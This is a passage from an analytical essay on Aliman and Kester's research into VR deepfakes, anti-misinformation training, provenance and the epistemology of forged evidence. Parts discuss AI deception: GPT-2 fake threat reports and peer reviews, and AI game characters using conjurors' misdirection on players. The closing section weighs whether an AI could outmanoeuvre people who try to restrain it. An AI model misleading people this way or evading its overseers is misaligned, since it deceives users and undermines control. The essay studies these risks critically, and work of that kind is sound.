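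In *From Embodied Abuse to Mass Disruption*, Baldry, Happa and colleagues (2024) have since applied fiction to immersive technology itself. They worked with participants to design attack scenarios for social gaming in extended reality, then used speculative fiction to extend the scenarios to attacks in which generative AI reaches very large numbers of people. From this they developed a threat model of how actions in a virtual environment can affect the real world. Their method resembles the first half of Aliman and Kester's procedure, which suggests that other researchers find the combination of fiction and threat modelling useful, but it is not evidence of whether the resulting defenses work.

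*Understanding and Mitigating New Harms in Immersive and Embodied Virtual Spaces* (Freeman, Frommel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop where 26 experts wrote outlines for episodes of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In one of the six outlines, a stalker believes he is a woman's husband because scammers have married him to an AI persona made from her stolen photos and videos. His evidence includes recordings from the country's official VR platform. The story is about immersive deception, but none of the six centres on faked journalism. Freeman and colleagues present their themes as the ones that most interested the participants, not necessarily the most pressing, and they left solutions for a later workshop.

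So different groups imagine different threats, and all of them may miss what attackers actually do. For example, many of Daepp and colleagues' interviewees expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes but did not see one.

Aliman and Kester accept this, following the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge. They compare their method to penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own system. The testers may miss a weakness, or they may find one that attackers never use because it costs too much or no longer interests them.

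That answers anyone who expects predictions, but it is less satisfying for someone with a limited budget, who needs to know whether a week of writing stories reveals more threats than a week with a checklist or a file of recent incidents. A fair trial would give similar teams the same amount of time with each method, then check which of the threats they listed had occurred.

### Can people learn to spot fakes without distrusting everything?

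Artists had already built something close to Aliman and Kester's mixed training before the conference paper appeared. Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund's installation *In Event of Moon Disaster* imagines that the Apollo 11 astronauts could not leave the Moon. A deepfake Richard Nixon delivers the address his speechwriter had prepared for that case. The installation is a design fiction built on a downward counterfactual, though the artists do not use those terms. Bye interviewed them for *#846 DocLab* when the installation was shown in Amsterdam in November 2019. Visitors sat in a reconstructed 1960s living room and watched on a period television, and a newspaper on the coffee table explained deepfakes.

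Panetta and Burgund wanted visitors to believe the speech for a while and then discover how they had been fooled. Panetta told one person who saw a prototype that the project was about misinformation and deepfakes, but that person still concluded that Nixon must have recorded the speech in advance, just in case. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a warning may not be enough when people can find an innocent explanation. Participants in the headset attack by Yang and colleagues similarly attributed the differences to glitches.

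Burgund told Bye that he did not want visitors to leave believing nothing, since some people would welcome that result. Any training against fakes carries a serious risk of making people distrust real reports too. Suppose a viewer sees ten real reports and ten fakes, and believes eight of the real ones and six of the fakes. After training, she believes five of the real ones and three of the fakes. She falls for half as many fakes, but she is no better at telling the two apart, and she has stopped believing three true reports.

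The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, cites research by Johansson and colleagues in which games meant to "inoculate" players against disinformation increased their general scepticism more than their ability to tell true from false. It warns that such games could worsen distrust of AI there.

Two other studies had more encouraging results. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short trainings on 1,200 people in the United States. The trainings ranged from written tips to repeated practice with feedback. The repeated practice is probably the closest flat-screen equivalent of Aliman and Kester's mixed news. The trainings improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, without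 reducing their trust in real images.

The other is *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion. In July 2026, 851 American adults began a survey in which they rated claims as true or false, and some were first given a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation. In the groups given the briefing, 15% dropped out, mostly while reading it, compared with 8% in the other groups. The researchers calculated that this difference could not have reversed the direction of their main results. Still, people who will not finish a page about misinformation may also be unwilling to put on a headset to learn about it.

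General distrust therefore seems to be an avoidable side effect, at least for still images and written claims. Neither study used VR. The nearest VR evidence is Huang's *Enhancing Information Security Behavior* (2025), a master's thesis from Taiwan on ordinary computer security. Huang put people through simulated cyberattacks in a headset, guided by an AI assistant. (The English abstract gives 213 participants and the Chinese one 273.) Huang concludes that the training made people take threats more seriously, feel better able to cope and behave more securely. However, someone can learn to handle a cyberattack without learning to recognise a forged street scene, so the thesis supports VR training in general more than it supports using VR to teach people to spot forgeries.

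Unlike written tips, training with fake VR news could also create the kind of memories that worry Aliman and Kester, given the source confusion that Rubo and colleagues measured. A trainee may remember the shooting a year later but forget that the instructor told her it was fake. Trainers could reduce this risk by setting the fakes in invented countries, though this would make the exercise less like real news.

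Researchers could measure both dangers fairly easily. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, tests people before training, afterwards with new images, and again later without a refresher. A VR version could use real and fake reports and also ask people at the last session which of the reported events had happened.

### Would provenance or detection do more?

A trained viewer still has to judge a scene from the inside, where a good forger has the most control. Provenance tools avoid this problem by attaching a verifiable record of who made a recording and whether anyone has altered it. Detection software looks for traces of forgery. Aliman and colleagues expect an arms race between forgers and forensic experts with no permanent winner, and they cite work on deepfakes that get past deepfake filters. Their doubts about detection seem reasonable, but they apply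 at least as much to human viewers, whose perception can't be updated quickly.

To protect against criminals who imitate a colleague's voice, Aliman and Kester recommend that people agree in person on a question that only insiders would understand, and change it from time to time. Someone who receives a suspicious call can then check the source by asking the question, without having to judge the voice. This takes almost no effort, and it should keep working however good voice cloning becomes, as long as outsiders don't learn the secret.

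The viewer of a news report has no such arrangement with the people on screen. A news organisation's digital signature could do a similar job if the headset displayed it in a way that other apps could not imitate. Current headsets do not reliably do this. Such a signature would probably protect viewers against forgeries that use a trusted newspaper's name better than any amount of training. It would do little for people who already distrust the newspaper, or for a genuine witness who films an event and has no organisation to sign the recording, so those cases would still depend on the viewer's judgment.

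Aliman and Kester do not ask anyone to choose between these approaches, and they write in the conference paper's abstract that there may be "no panacea". This is a fair reply to the complaint that each defense is incomplete, but it doesn't help anyone decide which to build first. On present evidence, a newsroom that can afford only one should sign its reports rather than commission a VR course.

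## What do the authors conclude about AI deception and truth more broadly?

Aliman and Kester published a companion article, *Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?*, on 15 December 2020. They argue that people do not live in a "post-truth" era, so whether malicious actors could use immersive falsehood to worsen one is the wrong question. In their view, faked scenes can do serious damage but cannot destroy truth or end people's ability to find errors. The argument takes most of its philosophy of science from Karl Popper.

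### Popper, swans and a fake observation

Aliman and Kester argue that people cannot lose direct access to physical reality by wearing a headset, because they never had it. People have to infer what is out there, and their expectations influence what they notice, which philosophers call the theory-ladenness of observation. The paper separates physical reality from social reality, which includes money and language, using an example from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Pluto exists whether or not anyone looks at it, so its existence is part of physical reality, but its status as a planet is part of social reality because it depends on how people define "planet".

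They give this first premise too much weight. A short-sighted driver always sees road signs through her glasses, but it still matters if someone scratches them.

They next distinguish truth from agreement. People often use "post-truth" to mean that a society no longer agrees on basic facts. Aliman and Kester accept that AIVR could badly distort social reality, including some democratic processes, but they reserve the word "truth" for what science tries to discover about physical reality.

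The argument next relies on Popper's asymmetry between verifying and falsifying, which means that observations can refute a general theory but cannot prove it. However many white swans we see, the next one may be black, and a single black swan counts against the claim that all swans are white. If science never had proof by observation, fake observations cannot take that proof away.

Aliman and Kester acknowledge that the same asymmetry creates a difficulty. If science depends on refutation, an attacker can target the refuting evidence. A forger could fake a black swan or persuade people that a real one is fake. Scientists mostly trust each other not to tamper with published results, and someone might exploit that trust with convincing immersive records of experiments that never took place. So there might be a "post-falsification" era even if there is no post-truth era.

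Aliman and Kester's answer relies on the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that no experiment tests a theory alone. If a thermometer shows 95 °C in a pan of boiling water, the textbook may be wrong about water, but the thermometer may also be faulty, or the kitchen may be high in the mountains. In practice, scientists give up a theory after several failures in different settings, or when they have a better one. Refutation was therefore already inconclusive before AI deception. A successful fake adds one more false background assumption for people to find and remove, which slows them down. Aliman and Kester call this "a matter of degree, rather than a matter of kind".

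Meanwhile, science can keep looking for better explanations. The physicist David Deutsch describes science as a search for explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that changing their details would spoil them. A myth that attributes winter to a goddess's grief is easy to vary, since her anger would explain it just as well. Explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because the tilt also has to account for summer in Australia during the European winter. Someone who fakes one observation doesn't change all the other facts that a good explanation covers.

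This argument succeeds in showing that people can still correct errors in principle. But a difference of degree can be very large. Suppose fact-checkers can expose ten fakes a week. If forgers release five a week, the fact-checkers keep up. If forgers release fifty, the backlog grows by forty every week, and most of the resulting errors go uncorrected for as long as they matter.

### Do recordings carry less information?

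Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, is more pessimistic. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) ("epistemic" means related to knowledge), he uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information to argue that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. People trust video partly because faking it used to take a lot of time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains.

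Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring. The colouring is a reliable warning where only coral snakes live, but less reliable where king snakes live too. Its value to a predator as a warning depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have it compared with a harmless one.

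One can apply the same comparison to the invented report of police firing on protesters. Suppose that a viewer at first thinks there is a 10% chance that the shooting happened, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she should multiply those odds by

P(video appears | shooting) ÷ P(video appears | no shooting).

Suppose that before deepfakes, such a video would appear in 50% of cases where there had been a shooting and 0.5% of cases where there had not. The ratio is 100, so the odds become 100 to 9 and she should be about 92% confident. If easier forgery raises the 0.5% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10 and her confidence to about 53%. The video may be genuine in both cases, but it is weaker evidence in the second because other people could easily have made one like it.

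Harris goes further and argues that the likely existence of fakes can threaten knowledge even when there are none. This resembles automated disconcertion, but Harris is concerned with what people can properly claim to know, not only whether they feel confused.

In a footnote, Aliman and Kester reply to Fallis's worry about deepfakes by attributing it to a Bayesian and empiricist view, in which science collects evidence to justify true beliefs. They argue that under Popper's and Deutsch's view, deepfakes do not put truth at risk. In a later chapter, they add that people can compare explanations without consciously updating probabilities.

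I don't think this answers the objection. Fallis's claim is about how much a viewer can learn from a video, which doesn't depend on the viewer's philosophy of science. Followers of Popper also need observations, because they have to accept that the bird in the recording was a black swan before it can refute anything. If forgers can easily produce black swans, a recording of one refutes less than it used to. The Duhem-Quine thesis makes the problem worse, since anyone who wants to protect a favourite theory can now adopt the convenient background assumption that the video is a deepfake.

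Habgood-Coote gives a better reply in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), arguing that deepfakes are much less worrying once one considers the social norms that govern recordings, and that the history of doctored photographs offers precedents. In the example above, 5% might be right for a video from an anonymous account, while a newspaper that fires people for forgery might keep the figure near 0.5%. Deepfakes would then make recordings less informative mainly when nobody can hold their makers to account.

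### Courts, voters and journalists

A juror usually has to decide whether a particular event happened, such as whether an officer fired his gun one afternoon, rather than test a general theory. The event can't be repeated, and the swan example works almost the other way round. One genuine recording can establish that there was a shooting, but even many photographs of a quiet square can't rule one out. Forgery therefore threatens the positive evidence that Aliman and Kester think science can do without.

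*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake research, notes that people often regard video as the gold standard of proof and that deepfakes may jeopardize its use in courtrooms. It also describes many publications that speculate about such harms, so it is easier to argue that deepfakes endanger courts than to measure the danger.

If recordings become less reliable, testimony may too. The philosopher Regina Rini argues that the possibility of video evidence helps keep people honest, and the liar's dividend weakens that check. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on witnesses instead. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, considers Rini's argument more substantial than Fallis's.

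Journalists can use the method Aliman and Kester recommend, which is to check historical and forensic sources for contradictions, both within a source and between sources. The method relies on Popper's view that incoherence shows an account is false, although coherence doesn't show it is true. In the invented example, a reporter could compare the shadows in the scene with the stated time and check whether any hospital admitted people with gunshot wounds. The test also works against people who falsely call a genuine video fake, because they have to explain the wounded as well.

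All this takes time. A court may have months and a newsroom perhaps a day, but many voters have only an evening. Harris points out that people may decide that sorting real from fake isn't worth the work, even if they know how. An attacker who releases the police report a few days before an election only needs the checking to last until after the vote. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that slower falsification could cause serious complications in law enforcement, journalism and politics. Still, their main conclusion is much more reassuring about science over decades than about an election next week.

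### Attacks on science itself

In *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks*, Aliman and Kester (2021) considered people who deliberately use AI-generated material to distort what scientists or engineers believe. Their two cases were fake data that misleads security engineers and generated text that manipulates scientific writing. They described such attacks as feasible but not yet common.

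Their book chapter *Immoral programming* (2022) calls these "deepfake science attacks" and includes fake peer reviews among them. Some of the evidence was already fairly strong. Ranade and colleagues had adapted GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write false reports of cyber threats, and cybersecurity experts labelled most of them true. Automated defences that learn from such reports could learn the wrong things. In a small study, Bartoli and Medvet misled experienced reviewers with reviews written by GPT-2.

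Aliman and Kester's own trial is only an illustration. They ran GPT-2 twenty times on an extract from their chapter and selected fragments of the output by hand. The fabrications included a citation to an article in the *American Journal of Physics* on deepfaked theses at Cambridge.

They propose three defenses that concern knowledge:

- **Explanation-anchored science:** researchers judge work by how well it explains something, not mainly by its data. Journals could assess a study's plan before any results exist, a format known as a registered report.
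- **Trust-disentangled science:** reviewers judge the content of a paper whatever its source, so detecting AI authors matters much less.
- **Adversarial science:** researchers state their theories boldly, so that others can refute them quickly, and look for ways to attack their own best ideas.

Seven further proposals concern creativity, including one to use language models to provoke unusual ideas. Aliman and Kester also imagine a filter before peer review, where human evaluators would help keep out texts that explain nothing. They concede that science can become resilient to these attacks but not immune, and that nobody should fully automate the defenses.

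The second defense suits some kinds of research much better than others. A competent reader can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, but nothing in the report of a clinical trial can show that the 400 patients existed. Ranade and colleagues' experts read the content and still got most of the fakes wrong. Registered reports are also vulnerable, since a dishonest researcher can submit an excellent plan and then invent the results.

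Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, describe public assertions as resting on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. By that account, a reader who ignores the source discards much of her evidence. Aliman and Kester limit their advice to science and accept that people may want to keep bots out of their romantic or social lives. But much of science is also testimony about what happened in a laboratory.

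### A game of magic and discovery

The two later AIVR papers return to these concerns in VR and treat them as matters of epistemic security, the protection of a society's processes for creating knowledge and reasoning. *VR, Deepfakes and Epistemic Security* (2022) proposes research on training in VR and on deepfake text. Deepfake text widens the threat because a conversational AI character in a virtual world could mislead people by talking to them, without any faked news scene.

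*AI-Related Misdirection Awareness in AIVR* appears to date from 2023, since Aliman and Kester cite web pages they consulted in August of that year. They discuss the psychology of magic, the study of how conjurors mislead an audience's perception, memory or reasoning. A conjuror may tell a joke to draw people's eyes away from her hand, or retell the trick so that they misremember it. Aliman and Kester suggest that AI characters in a VR game could use seven such techniques on the players. They describe the design but report no trial of it.

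The game has two levels. The first updates Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to work out which of two hidden participants is a woman, and a machine then replaces the man. Aliman and Kester expect that AI can become indistinguishable from a person at this level.

At the second level, the evaluator compares two virtual rooms. One contains a human scientist with two AI assistants. In the other, an AI, perhaps one trained on the scientist's past work, takes the scientist's place. The evaluator has to identify the real scientist, who can show she is human by creating something new and surprising on the spot.

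The premise is that nobody can fake the discovery of a new explanation, and that current AI cannot make one. Aliman and Kester wrote in 2022 that language models cannot create explanatory knowledge.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 cast serious doubt on this premise. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One was that no method can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of length n in substantially fewer than about n² steps. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which makes it a black swan in Popper's terms, a counterexample that refutes a general claim. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened.

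Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released that month. The proof shows that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, although many researchers had expected an exponent of 2. OpenAI had published the method that reaches this speed in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved that it works. The November paper also formalises the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

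No model could have copied these results, because nobody had them. It is less clear whether they are explanations. The method for the three numbers mainly shows that something is possible. The matrix proof comes closer to an explanation, because it also gives a reason why no faster method exists, and proofs are extremely hard to vary. Neither result is a new theory of nature like relativity, which is the sort of discovery Aliman and Kester have in mind. The results therefore don't settle whether AI can produce such a theory, but they are strong evidence against the simpler view that AI only imitates.

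Aliman and Kester could answer that the models did not *consciously* understand what they had proved. They may be right, but the game could not show this, because the evaluator observes only what the participants say and do. Few scientists could make a discovery on demand during a VR session, and a strong model might do better. Aliman and Kester allow for this by making success depend on how willing and determined the participants are.

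The premise then becomes very hard to refute, because if the scientist fails to stand out, she may not have tried hard enough, and if the AI succeeds, it may not have been conscious. Popper thought a theory was better the more it ruled out, and this one rules out very little. The advice to separate content from source works better in mathematics, where people can check the proof about the three numbers regardless of who or what wrote it.

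### "Eternal creativity" or "artificial stupidity"?

On this view, what AI cannot do also determines how to make it safe. Aliman and colleagues contrast two long-term approaches. "Artificial stupidity", which Yampolskiy helped develop, means limiting AI so it does not far exceed human abilities. "Eternal creativity" comes from Aliman's thesis and related work.

| | Artificial stupidity | Eternal creativity |
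|---|---|---|
| **What regulators look at** | how capable a system is | whether it can consciously create and understand explanations |
| **What they do about it** | cap its abilities at roughly human level | strengthen the abilities of people and AI together |
| **How they treat hardware** | restrict memory, speed and processing to match a human | combine different kinds of system according to what each does well |

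The second approach's maxim is "the price of security is eternal creativity". It follows from Popper's point that future knowledge can't be predicted. Since nobody can foresee what attackers will think of, no fixed set of rules will be enough, and defenders have to keep inventing new defenses.

The approach also includes what Aliman and colleagues call the AI safety paradox, which is that people cannot both fully control an AI and have it fully share their values. They hold that people can control present-day AI, but it understands too little of human morality to share their values in every domain. An AI that could consciously create explanations might work out shared values with people, but nobody could predict or control it, and it would deserve rights like theirs.

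Artificial stupidity has an obvious weakness as a defense against malicious design, because a forger will not limit his own system. Artificial stupidity might even help him. Aliman and colleagues give the example of Google Duplex, a telephone AI whose designers added "hmm" and "uh" to its speech. Such hesitations make a machine sound more human, which is what someone cloning a voice wants. Limiting a system makes more sense for a careful developer who fears losing control of it by accident.

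Eternal creativity describes the contest between forgers and defenders more accurately, but its premises do not justify confidence that people can control AI. A chess program has no conscious understanding and still beats people who are doing their best to stop it. An AI might likewise outmanoeuvre the people who try to restrain it, so regulators would have reason to monitor a system's capabilities even if Aliman and Kester are right that it lacks conscious understanding. Aliman and colleagues leave the choice between the two approaches open and allow that neither may solve the long-term problem.
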